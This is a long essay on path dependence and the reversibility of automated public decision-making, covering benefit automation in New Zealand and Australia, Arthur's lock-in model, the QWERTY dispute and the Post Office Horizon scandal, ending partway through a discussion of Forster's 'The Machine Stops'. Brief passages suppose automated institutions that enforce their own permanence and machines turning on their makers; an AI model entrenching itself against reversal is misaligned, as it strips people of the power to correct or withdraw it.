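# Path Dependence and Irreversibility in Machine-Governed Societies

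## Machine-governed societies and the meaning of reversal

Governments have long used computers to pay benefits, assess taxes and rank applications. Since 2025, several have introduced laws or plans under which automated systems make some of these decisions with little or no human involvement. In a machine-governed society, automated systems make, or in practice settle, a large share of public decisions. If such a society comes to regret the arrangement, whether it can take the decisions back depends partly on how much it handed over and partly on what counts as taking them back.

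In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) defines automatic authorities as computational systems through which some people exercise power over others, by substantially determining what those others may know, what they may have and what their options will be. Whether a system counts as AI matters little to Lazar, because a list of rules in old-fashioned code can determine someone's income as firmly as a neural network can. Under Lazar's rough test, a system itself very likely holds power if it can substantially affect people, could have done otherwise, and is not under the effective control of some other agent. Where software only applies rules that officials wrote, the officials hold the power and the software is their tool.

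### Degrees of delegation

The lowest degree of machine governance is advice. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. The department told IBTimes UK that staff will always decide the cases the model selects (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*). The model's choices still affect claimants because they determine who goes through a review, and only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the department's tools.

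At the next degree, the machine decides unless a person objects. New Zealand's parliament passed a law of this kind at the end of May 2026 under urgency, a procedure for passing bills faster, as 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reported. The Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), defines an automated decision as one with no substantial human involvement. When a dependent child turns 18, the system drops the child from the caregiver's benefit unless the caregiver confirms that the child is still in education and financially dependent. When a client does not answer a regular review in time, the system suspends the payment. Staff check some cases first, such as those of people who have reported no change in their circumstances for three years. Clients can also challenge a decision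 afterwards, and a person will always do that review, according to *Modernising our processes*, a notice from the ministry's benefits service, Work and Income, but the client has to ask for it.

In Australia, an algorithm alone sets the level of funding for older people's home care, using answers that an assessor records in an interview. The eight levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and an error of one level raises or lowers a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. The government removed the assessors' power to override the result, against expert advice, because it wanted consistent results across thousands of people. That reason has merit, since assessors with discretion will differ from one another. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*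 reported that in October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, called for a change in the law to let assessors override mistakes. The Ombudsman did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy, Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* notes, so the investigation established that assessors cannot correct a bad result but not how often bad results occur.

"Alone" needs qualifying. Applicants can appeal, and some 800 had asked for a review by April 2026. The Australian National Audit Office's *aged care single assessment system* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, which on Lazar's test makes it an instrument of whoever wrote the rules. The decision has moved from the assessor in the room to officials who set the rules for everyone in advance.

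At the highest degree, the system also sets the rules, which it can do without drafting policy. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes software that disability examiners for the US Social Security Administration must use. The software fixes the order in which they consider evidence and the options they see at each stage. In one update, the agency reconfigured the software to block examiners from using a particular rule to direct a decision, but left the regulation unchanged. People chose that change, but because they made it in code, the public had no notice of it and a reviewing court would have little reason to ask about it.

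The same thing can happen without anyone choosing it. In 2022 Australia changed its law to give officials discretion over whether to cancel a job seeker's payment, in effect returning the decision to people. But nobody updated the software to allow for that discretion, and it kept cancelling payments automatically under the old rule for two years, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The error went unnoticed until September 2023, when outside lawyers found it while advising on something else, and the department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations.

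Official descriptions are a poor guide to how much machines govern. In September 2025, Albania's parliament approved a cabinet that included a chatbot, Diella, as a minister with a role in public procurement. A year later, the head of the procurement agency said that the project was still in development, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. The United Arab Emirates plans to move half of its government sectors, services and operations within two years to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as analyse them. One finance executive told Computer Weekly that the target is achievable if it covers services in which AI merely assists (*UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*). Meeting the target could therefore mean that the government takes a lot of advice from machines or that it has stopped deciding many things itself.

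### Path dependence, lock-in and irreversibility

Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier choices or accidents that could have gone otherwise. Railway gauge is a standard example. In the late 1820s George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway with a track width he knew from coal tramways, and other builders copied it. More than half the world's railways now use that width, although engineers see advantages in wider track. Spain and Russia run trains on wider gauges, so the width itself does not explain why it became the most common.

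Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence, and it is harder to define. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill at Forethought, argues that defining it as a state a society cannot escape misses some of the central cases. A society is also locked in if its rulers keep shaping it in the same way indefinitely, even though they could change their views and alter it. A small version would be a country where any minister could end automated benefit decisions with a signature, but nobody who wants to do so ever becomes minister. Knowing that reversal is possible therefore doesn't tell us whether it will happen.

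MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. This makes lock-in a matter of degree, because no sharp line separates notable uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty. Under this definition, a locked-in society can also keep changing, like an economy that swings forever between boom and bust.

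The definition concerns forecasts, but a society that wants to leave an arrangement needs to know what keeps it in place. For that purpose, it is more useful to call an arrangement locked in when it persists because people would lose too much by leaving, are prevented from leaving, or no longer want to leave. MacAskill's rulers are an example of the third case.

Irreversibility is strict when nobody can restore the earlier state, and practical when nobody can restore it at an acceptable cost and within an acceptable time. A wrongly cancelled benefit can involve both kinds. The office may take unacceptably long to repay the money, and it cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. Practical irreversibility also depends on circumstances. People may accept spending a year rebuilding a claims office if the automated system keeps running, but not if the system has just failed and rents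 are due.

Reversal in a machine-governed society should mean that people regain the power to make decisions, whether or not every detail of the earlier state is restored. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that even after far larger losses, a civilisation can recover without reproducing its old institutions. A machine-governed society may likewise be free to build new offices for human decision-makers even if it cannot restore the old ones.

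### Replacement, resumption and abolition

People who say that a government can "always change its mind" about an automated system may mean any of three things. A benefits office, for example, might automate its regular reviews, as New Zealand's is doing.

Replacement means swapping one automated system for another. An office buys new software, moves its records and tests the results against old cases. This can be expensive and can go wrong, but the office needs no more caseworkers than it had before. When people complain about a bad supplier or a faulty formula, replacement may be all they want.

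Resumption means that people do the work again, which requires things the office can't buy from a supplier, such as experienced staff. Suppose the system makes a million routine decisions a year and a trained person needs fifteen minutes for each. That is 250,000 hours of work, or about 170 full-time staff at 1,500 hours a year, before counting supervisors, trainers, or the months in which new staff are slow and make mistakes. In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), the Public Service Association, a trade union with an interest in the matter, complains that New Zealand's ministry has lost hundreds of staff while speeding up automation. The ministry replies, in effect, that automation will not replace staff where a case needs a person, and its staff do still handle reviews and the more complicated claims. In 2026, with the new law only months old,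 New Zealand could probably resume the work if it chose to, but it is unclear how long that will remain true if nobody does the routine cases.

The New Zealand law also shows how the amount of work can grow, because it extends the duty of regular review, at least once every 52 weeks, to ten more kinds of payment. Software can do these reviews cheaply. Staff who took the work back would have more reviews to do than their predecessors did, unless Parliament also repealed the duty. They would also add to costs when the government expects the wider package of automation and review changes to save NZ$158 million over five years.

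Abolition means giving up a whole class of machine. For the benefits office, this would require a law banning all automated benefit decisions, regardless of supplier. Repealing the 2026 Act would not be enough, because earlier law already allowed some automation. Parliament would have to define an automated decision, including whether a spreadsheet that calculates the weekly rate makes one, and someone would have to check that the practice did not gradually return. Abolition also involves all the difficulty of resumption, unless the country is willing to leave the work undone.

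Overriding a single decision is not reversal in any of these senses. A New Zealand client who wins a review gets a different answer from the same system, and the change the Ombudsman wants in Australia would leave the algorithm in place. The power to override does matter for reversal, though, because it keeps some people in practice at making the decisions.

### Five conditions for reversal

To reverse an arrangement on purpose, a society needs five things.

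- It needs authority to order the reversal. Some person or body must have the legal power to withdraw the system, and the order has to reach the software, which is where Australia's 2022 change failed.
- It needs people able to do the work, with enough current knowledge of the rules and the cases to decide them properly.
- It needs an affordable substitute. This may be another system or a staffed office, but it must exist, or be quick to build, at a price the budget can bear.
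- It needs the wish to reverse, held by people with enough influence to act on it and for long enough to finish.
- It needs enough freedom from outside pressure. A government may want to withdraw a system and still keep it, for fear that a rival state that keeps its own will gain an advantage.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not amount to permanent loss, because people may retain decision rights, replacement options and institutions capable of revising the arrangement. These cover authority and the substitute fairly well, but the other conditions on this list need separate mention. A country can keep its courts, parliament and choice of suppliers and still have nobody trained to decide a claim, or nobody who wants to.

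The kinds of reversal depend on these conditions to different degrees. Replacement hardly needs people able to do the work, so it can stay easy long after resumption has become hard. Abolition depends most on freedom from pressure, since other countries may keep the machines. But resumption and abolition both need all five conditions. If a society had four chances in five of meeting each condition, and the conditions were independent, it would have only about one chance in three of meeting them all. In reality the conditions are linked. For instance, a shortage of trained staff raises the price of a substitute, and a high price weakens the wish to reverse.

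Each mechanism of lock-in removes one or more of these conditions. Early adoption, which economists have modelled formally, makes the substitute more expensive, and vested interests work against the wish to reverse. When skills go unused, society loses the people able to do the work. Transfers of legal power can take away the authority to order a reversal, dependence can change what people want, and rivalry between states and firms puts them under pressure not to reverse. Automated institutions that enforce their own permanence could remove several conditions at once, and MacAskill regards such institutions as a real prospect with more advanced AI.

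### What fiction can show

Novelists imagined some of these mechanisms before governments had computers. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground and rely on a machine for everything, and when it breaks down nobody understands it well enough to repair it. A story like this sets out the steps from convenience to helplessness, so readers can judge whether real people would take each one. It cannot show how likely the outcome is, because stories need a crisis, and offices that change their software every ten years without incident would be missing from fiction however common they were. Many popular stories also add a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the mechanisms of harm do not require this assumption. If the characters would still be unable to go back without it, the story has described a mechanism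 that may apply to real institutions. Finding out how often it does requires evidence about those institutions.

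## How early adoption and vested interests make a system hard to replace

Even the easiest kind of reversal, replacing one automated system with another, can take more than a decade. The British Post Office began trying to replace Horizon, its branch accounting software, in 2015, and its branches were still using it in late 2026, seven years after a court found that Horizon's faults could create false debts. Economists explain such persistence mainly by cost, because a system with many users is more useful to each of them, which makes a new system look worse by comparison. Political theorists put more emphasis on the people who benefit from a system and have the power to keep it.

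### Arthur's model of two technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known formal version of the cost explanation in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He supposes that two technologies, A and B, each improve as more people adopt them. Nobody owns either one, so nobody can cut its price to win customers. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses once, taking whichever technology offers the higher return at that moment. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

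Suppose local councils are choosing software to assess benefit claims, and one option is system A. Each council that chooses A makes it a little more valuable to the next, because there are then more trained staff to hire, more faults with known fixes and more neighbours with compatible records.

Now take a council that prefers B. Before anyone else has adopted, A is worth *a* to it and B is worth *b*, which is larger. Every earlier adopter then adds *s* to the value of the technology it chose. If n(A) councils have chosen A and n(B) have chosen B, this council would get *a* + *s* × n(A) from A and *b* + *s* × n(B) from B. It goes against its own taste and picks A when the first sum is larger, which happens when

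n(A) − n(B) > (*b* − *a*) / *s*

The left side is A's lead, and the right side is the taste gap divided by the gain per earlier adopter. If the gap is 4 and the gain is 0.1, the threshold is 40. A council that prefers B is indifferent when A's lead is exactly 40, and one more adopter of A makes it pick A. Every later council then picks A too, since those that preferred A all along have even less reason to choose B, and A's lead keeps growing. If B had gained a lead of the same size instead, every later council would have picked B.

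Before that point, the winner depends on the order in which councils arrive, so the same councils in a different order could have settled on the other technology. The lead rises by one when a council that prefers A arrives and falls by one when a council that prefers B does, like a running count of heads minus tails. Such a count is certain to cross one threshold or the other eventually, and with these numbers it takes about 1,700 adopters on average. If each earlier adopter added 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold would fall to 20 and the average to about 440. If earlier adopters added nothing, luck would average out and each technology would end up with about half the market. In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur uses the term non-ergodicity for cases like this one, in which small accidents do not always average out.

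The model also shows why delay makes reversal expensive. Suppose the government wants every council to use B. When the two technologies are level, a subsidy of just over 4 per council wins over even those that prefer A. Once A leads by 1,000, each council gets 100 more from A, before counting its own preference, so the subsidy has to exceed 96 for councils that prefer B and 104 for the others. This is hysteresis, where undoing a change takes a larger push than causing it did. Arthur concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies will not easily shift such a market.

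The winner can also be the worse technology, as another of Arthur's examples shows. In it, B improves faster than A as more people adopt it. The first adopter would get 10 from A and only 4 from B, but with more than thirty adopters B gives the higher return. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, and B never gets enough users to overtake it. Everyone ends up with less than they could have had, even though each adopter chose sensibly.

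### The dispute over QWERTY

The standard example of an inferior system that became dominant is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that typists still use QWERTY because it was ahead in the 1890s, when touch typing spread. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing recovered the cost of retraining within ten days. Typists didn't learn Dvorak's layout because few offices had the machines, and offices didn't buy the machines because few typists knew the layout. David attributed QWERTY's persistence to three conditions: typists' skills had to match their machines, a layout became cheaper for each user as it became more common, and retraining a typist was much harder than altering a machine.

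In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard layout. They found signs that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had been involved in the Navy experiments, and that the Navy had measured its two groups of typists differently. They also cited a 1956 study by Earle Strong for the US General Services Administration, in which ten typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further practice, they improved more slowly than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias. On the available evidence, Dvorak's layout may be slightly better, but David's claim that anyone could recover the cost of switching in ten days has little support.

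Liebowitz and Margolis later made a more general argument about what anyone claiming path dependence has to prove. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* divides such claims into three degrees, according to what people knew and what they could have done about it.

- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm. An agency picks one of two equally good systems and keeps it for twenty years.
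- In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. People regret it, and changing course now would cost more than it is worth.
- In third-degree path dependence, people know of a better arrangement that they could feasibly reach, or knew of one when they chose, and they fail to take it.

Only the third degree of path dependence justifies intervention, because it is the only one in which someone has a better option to put in place. The test includes the cost of switching. Suppose a new benefits system would bring gains worth £150 million over its lifetime, and switching would cost £200 million. By this standard, keeping the old system is not a mistake, even if the staff hate it. If switching would cost £100 million and the agency still keeps the old system, someone should intervene.

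Replacing a system only when the benefits exceed the cost of switching is a sensible rule for spending money, but it doesn't measure lock-in. An agency that stays because leaving would cost £50 million more than it is worth has made no error, but it is still locked in. The rule's result also depends on whose costs and benefits are counted. Liebowitz and Margolis count the benefits to society as a whole, whereas an agency tends to consider its own budget.

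They doubt that the third degree is common in markets, partly because real technologies have owners. The owner of a better technology can pay early adopters to join and recover the money from later ones, and can afford to pay more than the owner of a worse technology. Their main historical case is home video. Sony launched its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market nearly to itself for almost two years. In the summer of 1977 RCA began selling recorders in the rival VHS format, which could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Picture quality was much the same, but VHS used a larger cassette, so it could always offer longer recording for a given quality. In Arthur's terms, Sony's lead had not reached the threshold, because buyers cared a great deal about playing time. Most eventual buyers also had not yet bought a recorder, whereas a country's pension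 payment system rarely has most of its users still to join.

The two sides disagree most directly about foresight. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if adopters know B will be better once enough people use it, they will all choose B. Arthur argues that expectations can make lock-in worse. Both outcomes are possible in Arthur's example. Each adopter does best with B if everyone expects B to win, but if everyone expects A to win, an adopter who picks B alone gets 4 instead of at least 10 from A. Adopters therefore need to know what the others will do as well as the payoffs.

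*Path Dependence* (Margolis and Liebowitz, 1998) concludes that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes lack empirical support in private markets. It adds that less is known outside markets, where a machine-governed society makes most of its choices.

### Pierson on politics and markets

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that politics is more prone to lock-in than markets are. A political choice usually succeeds only if many others make the same one, so people hesitate to break away alone. Laws bind everybody, including those who would rather opt out. People who win power can use it to change the rules in their own favour, making them harder to remove. It is often hard to tell whether a policy is working, or who is responsible if it isn't.

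Pierson adds that the forces that correct mistakes in markets are weaker in politics. A firm with a bad product loses customers to a rival, but a claimant can't take a pension to another ministry. Politicians who face an election in three years have little reason to pay for a replacement that will be ready in six. Constitutions and procedures also deliberately slow change to stop each new government from undoing everything.

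David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, reached a related view from economics. Institutions help people coordinate because everyone expects others to follow the same conventions. Organisations also build up channels and codes for passing information, which resemble durable equipment because they are costly to create and last a long time. In an automated agency the comparison is nearly literal, because its software contains many of the codes.

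Competition for British public computing contracts looks weak, though the evidence is rough. When the tax authority, HMRC, decided to leave three data centres run by Fujitsu, it approached five large cloud companies. Amazon Web Services ended up as the only bidder for a ten-year contract worth nearly £500 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon Web Services bags Fujitsu's HMRC loss*. Sources told the magazine that some suppliers had withdrawn partly because they thought the tender favoured Amazon. Governments can still move work away from a particular company, since HMRC aims to be out of Fujitsu's data centres by June 2028 and the Pentagon has changed its AI supplier. But HMRC's new contract is long enough to make it dependent on one supplier again.

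The Police National Computer, a database of criminal records and vehicles, has been running since 1974. The Home Office began work on a replacement in 2016 and meant to finish in 2020. It now expects to switch off the old system in late 2027 or early 2028 and is paying for both in the meantime, as Clubic's *Le Royaume-Uni paie 9,5 millions de livres pour maintenir un système* reported. The ministry asked whether any other company could maintain the old system, got no response, and gave Fujitsu another year for £9.5 million. The replacement has to do everything the old system does for 120,000 users in about 150 organisations, without interrupting police work, according to the Home Office's *LEDS* (2026). The police face the problem Arthur described, because no force can sensibly move to a new records system before the others do.

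This case also raises a difficulty for Pierson. A government can order every police force to change systems on the same day, which no buyer of a video recorder could do. That power should make coordination easier, but it helps less when a botched change would leave officers without records. In this case, the timetable depends on the users. The Home Office aims to start moving them to the new system from March 2027, if they are ready, and will switch the old one off only after police forces confirm that they can do without it.

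Slow procedure matters more for the National Health Service's data platform, run by the American company Palantir. Two parliamentary committees called for the contract to end within the past year. UA.News' *Великобритания продлила контракт Palantir с NHS до 2029 года*, relaying Politico, reported that ministers have instead confirmed it until 2029. They plan to start formally procuring a successor in the second half of 2027 and expect this to take 18 months. The health minister called the extension a bridge, which may be fair, since hospitals can't go without the platform while officials write a tender. But the time needed to choose another supplier made it almost automatic that ministers would keep Palantir for now.

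Rising prices are weaker evidence of lock-in. ITPro's *AWS cloud contract could cost Home Office over £1 billion* reports that the Home Office may spend £1.06 billion on its next contract with Amazon Web Services, against about £450 million for the one it signed in 2023. One member of the House of Lords has said that the ministry is being "held to ransom". However, the new sum covers up to four years instead of three, includes tax and pays for additional services. Some of the increase may also be because the Home Office uses the cloud more.

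Vested interests fit Pierson's account well, because the gains from a contract are concentrated and the costs are spread out. Fujitsu earned more than £2.5 billion from Horizon over 25 years, according to شبكة الطيف الإخبارية's *تم طرد فوجيتسو أخيرًا من مكتب البريد في صفقات استبدال Horizon*, an Arabic-language article that draws on Computer Weekly. That is about £100 million a year for one company, and less than £3 a year for each British income-tax payer, so Fujitsu probably put more effort into the question of renewal than taxpayers did.

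These cases fit Pierson's argument but can't prove it. All are British and became news because they went badly. Private banks also run software that is decades old, and nobody has compared how long public and private organisations of similar size take to replace similar systems. The evidence supports the narrower claim that public buyers often have only one realistic supplier and commonly take longer than a parliamentary term to replace a shared system.

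### Bureaucracy, momentum and reverse adaptation

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber counted fully developed bureaucracy "among those social structures which are the hardest to destroy". Officials divide the work into specialised tasks that only make sense together, and the public depends on the results every day. A new ruler, even an invading army, therefore finds it easier to replace the few people at the top and give the rest new orders than to replace the whole organisation. When Bismarck left office in 1890, the officials he had chosen carried on without him. Weber thought even burning the files would achieve little, because officials and citizens would keep to the habits the files had recorded.

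Automating a government office changes who defends it. Clerks have careers to protect and can vote and strike, so an automated office should have fewer defenders inside government than a staffed one. But it gains a supplier with a contract to protect, and the switching cost rises as former clerks lose the skills to do the work themselves.

People can choose to close a bureaucracy, and sometimes do, which is the obvious objection to Weber. The US Civil Aeronautics Board set air fares and assigned routes for four decades. Congress voted in 1978 to let airlines compete, and the board shut at the start of 1985. Its staff could not prevent this, but Congress no longer wanted anyone to set fares, so it didn't have to replace the board. Weber's claim is much stronger where the public still wants the work done, because a country will hardly stop paying pensions to get rid of its pension software.

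Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power networks, argues in the essay *Technological Momentum* (1994) that systems become harder to replace as they age. In his view, society shapes a young system more than the system shapes society, but the balance shifts as the system grows and acquires equipment, trained people, laws and organisations that suit one another. For example, the US government began building a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, during the First World War to power the production of explosives. The war ended before the dam was ready, but the government did not abandon it, and people spent years looking for another use until it became part of a public power scheme in the 1930s.

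Hughes would accept much of the objection from choice. He points to American car makers, which changed direction in the 1970s when oil prices, environmental law and foreign competition all pressed on them at once. People can redirect a mature system despite its momentum, but they usually need to change several parts of it together. For example, the Home Office can pay for a new police database, but it also has to move about 150 organisations and the systems they have connected to the old computer. The same effort achieves more while a system is small, but that is also when people know least about its faults.

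In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described "reverse adaptation", the adjustment of human ends to fit the available means, which is distinct from both switching costs and momentum. An organisation adopts a technique for one purpose, then over time redefines that purpose as whatever the technique does well. Winner observes that the organisations running large technical systems also seek missions that match the systems' capacities, and try to control the political bodies meant to regulate them. An agency that has adapted in this way may never notice that it should replace its system, because the system scores well on the agency's new goals.

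The objection from choice is harder to dismiss here, because people often revise their aims for good reasons when a new tool shows them what is possible. Software makes yearly reviews cheap, and Winner might see New Zealand's decision to extend them to more benefit payments as reverse adaptation, in which the end is adjusted to fit the means. A minister could answer that the state always wanted to check these payments but never had the staff. To tell these two explanations apart, one can ask whether people would have endorsed the new goal before they had the tool, and whether the people it burdens endorse it now. Without such evidence, reverse adaptation is too easy to allege, since any policy change made after buying a tool would count.

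### The Post Office's Horizon system

Horizon began as part of a larger project to give people a card for collecting welfare benefits at post offices. The government's social security department withdrew in May 1999. Ministers had considered cancelling the whole project, but the Post Office kept the part that automated its counters. It signed an agreement with Fujitsu's British business on 28 July 1999, according to a notice on Find a Tender, the government's contracts website. This was a small event with large consequences in Arthur's sense, because a slightly different decision that spring would have left the Post Office to buy another system.

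Horizon recorded each branch's sales and calculated how much cash it should hold. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, were liable for losses under their contracts. If Horizon showed more money than there was in the till, the subpostmaster was expected to pay the difference. Horizon had no legal power to decide that anyone was a thief, but in practice its figures often determined whether someone was treated as one.

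Some of the shortfalls were not real. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a screen froze while a staff member was recording an £8,000 cash delivery. Each further press of the Enter key recorded the delivery again, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* describes how the Post Office knew of bugs that a subpostmaster could not have seen and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

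Between 1999 and 2015, more than 700 branch managers received criminal convictions, and some went to prison. Prosecutors wrongly pursued about 1,000 people in all, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. Many others used their savings to cover the supposed losses. The public inquiry linked the scandal to 13 suicides. In England and Wales, the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, as a private prosecutor. It was also the supposed victim, the investigator and the customer that had chosen the software.

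#### The presumption that computers work correctly

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing this rule in 1997, and Parliament passed the repeal in 1999. Since it took effect, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), sums up the principle as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecutor has to prove that the software worked.

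The change had a reasonable motive, which was to avoid starting speeding trials with an engineer's testimony about the camera. But the barrister Paul Marshall, cited in Solicitors Journal, argues that the Law Commission relied on two false beliefs, that most computer errors are obvious to the operator and that operators cause most of them. If both were true, an honest defendant could easily point to a fault. But a subpostmaster could see only a shortfall on a screen, and the evidence that might have explained it was in technical records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office.

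The Post Office had argued for the change in its response to the Law Commission's consultation, and it began prosecuting on Horizon evidence in 2000, the year the presumption took effect. This clearly fits Pierson's description of an organisation helping to write a rule that later protects it. The Post Office probably did not foresee how the rule would work with faulty software. Even so, each conviction made the next easier, because the Post Office could tell courts that other courts had already accepted Horizon as reliable.

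Each conviction also gave the Post Office more reason not to look for faults, because admitting that Horizon could show a false shortfall would have cast doubt on every earlier case. An admission that would have been embarrassing after ten convictions was a threat to the organisation after 700. The effect resembles Arthur's model, with past convictions in place of past adopters. It also fits reverse adaptation, since the Post Office had bought Horizon to keep accurate accounts and ended up defending the claim that Horizon's accounts were accurate.

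Computer Weekly first reported the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, according to its *Eradicating Fujitsu and Horizon from the Post Office, step by step*. In 2019, a group led by Alan Bates won in the High Court, which found that Horizon contained "bugs, errors and defects" and that there was a material risk these had caused shortfalls. The Post Office had spent £100 million of public money fighting the case, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses*. Appeal judges began to overturn convictions in large numbers in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed most of the rest at once.

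Under Liebowitz and Margolis's scheme, the purchase in 1999 may have been an honest mistake of the second degree. What followed belongs to the third, because the Post Office had a better course available once it knew of hidden bugs. It could have disclosed the faults, investigated shortfalls properly and stopped using Horizon's figures as proof of theft, all without replacing the software. Switching costs therefore explain why the Post Office kept Horizon, but not why it kept prosecuting. The explanation for the prosecutions lies in its interests and in a legal rule that let it avoid the question of whether Horizon was reliable.

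The objection that people still choose is strongest here, because managers, lawyers and engineers made particular decisions, and police are now focusing on 15 suspects. But the subpostmasters, who most wanted change, had no authority over the system and no access to the evidence. They needed about twenty years, and help from journalists and a few members of parliament, to force the people in authority to act.

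The presumption has also lasted. The government asked for views on it in early 2025, and it was still the law when Solicitors Journal called for urgent reform that October. Abolishing it outright would create difficulties for prosecutors in fraud and sexual offence cases, who rely on large amounts of digital material. The ministry proposed to separate evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, from material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. A reformed rule could then apply only to software-generated evidence.

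#### Three attempts at replacement

The Post Office began a project to move to IBM in 2015, found it too complex and returned to Fujitsu. After the 2019 judgment it started to build its own system, New Branch IT, but abandoned it in 2024 as costs rose. The Post Office's chairman, Nigel Railton, told the public inquiry that the project had been "set up to fail", largely because of the decision to build in-house. The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year* reported that in November 2025 the Post Office, with neither replacement in place, agreed to pay Fujitsu £47 million for another year. A government spokesperson blamed past under-investment, which is an example of the short time horizon that Pierson describes.

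Paul Anastassi, the Post Office's technology chief, told Computer Weekly that Horizon has more than 80 components, of which Fujitsu manages only about half. They connect to the Post Office's finance system and data platform, among other things. The till software that people usually call Horizon is only the front end, so replacing it leaves the rest of the system in place. In the third attempt to replace Horizon, one supplier takes over and runs the existing system, while another provides new till software that retailers already use elsewhere.

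In May 2026 the Post Office chose Accenture to run Horizon and the American firm OneView Commerce to supply the tills. Accenture signed in June, but the Post Office delayed signing the till contract three times, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026). OneView Commerce (2026) announced its contract, worth £141 million before tax, on 24 August and said it would introduce the new tills in phases. The Post Office also signed with Escher, as its *All suppliers now in place for Horizon Replacement Programme* confirmed. Escher had supplied part of the original Horizon in 1999.

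Anastassi had expected Fujitsu to leave eight to twelve months after the Post Office signed the two main contracts, which would now be between April and August 2027. Fujitsu's current extension ends on 31 March 2027, and the Post Office has said in its contract notice that it may need another six to twelve months. Anastassi expects the last of Horizon to be gone by 2030, fifteen years after the first attempt to replace it and eleven years after the judgment.

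These prospects are better than before because the Post Office has given up the bespoke design that made its in-house project fail, it has signed contracts, and subpostmasters sat in on the suppliers' presentations. Comparing the contracts with the redress also suggests how poorly the earlier sums reflected the harm. The two main contracts came to about £490 million with tax when the Post Office awarded them. By 30 September 2026, the state had paid about £1,731 million in redress to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. If the Post Office had taken the harm to subpostmasters into account, it would have had far more reason to question the old system, though a new system alone would not have prevented that harm if the Post Office had trusted its figures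 just as blindly.

Fujitsu kept the advantage of being an existing supplier even after the Horizon scandal. By July 2026 it had paid nothing towards redress. It had paused bids for new government customers but could still compete for work with existing ones, including a reported £61 million contract for the system that processes self-assessment tax returns, according to LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout*.

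The Post Office's next supplier has begun to acquire the same advantage. According to Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme*, Accenture has to absorb Fujitsu's knowledge, working methods and key people to take over Horizon. The Stack's *Post Office skips tender to spend another £54m with Accenture* reported that the Post Office separately gave Accenture £54 million of work on its corporate systems without a competition. The Post Office said no other company knew those systems well enough to do the work in time.

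## How people lose the skills needed to take the work back

A government can lose the staff it would need to take the work back without ever deciding to. Accenture can hope to take over the UK Post Office's Horizon system because people at Fujitsu still know how it works. In Forster's *The Machine Stops*, nobody who knows how the Machine works is left by the time it fails.

### Forster and Asimov on lost skills

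In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", each person lives alone in an underground room, where even music and conversation come through the Machine. Its designers left full instructions when they died. Their successors each mastered one portion, and the better they knew it, the less they understood of their neighbours' work. The instructions survived, but nobody knew enough of them to see how the parts fitted together. This did no visible harm for years, because the Machine kept working.

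Then the Central Committee announces the abolition of respirators, which people need in order to breathe on the surface. Few people go there and most think the habit vulgar, so only a few lecturers complain. The equipment for leaving disappears when almost nobody wants to leave. (People also begin to worship the Machine, but that is a change in what they value, not in what they can do.)

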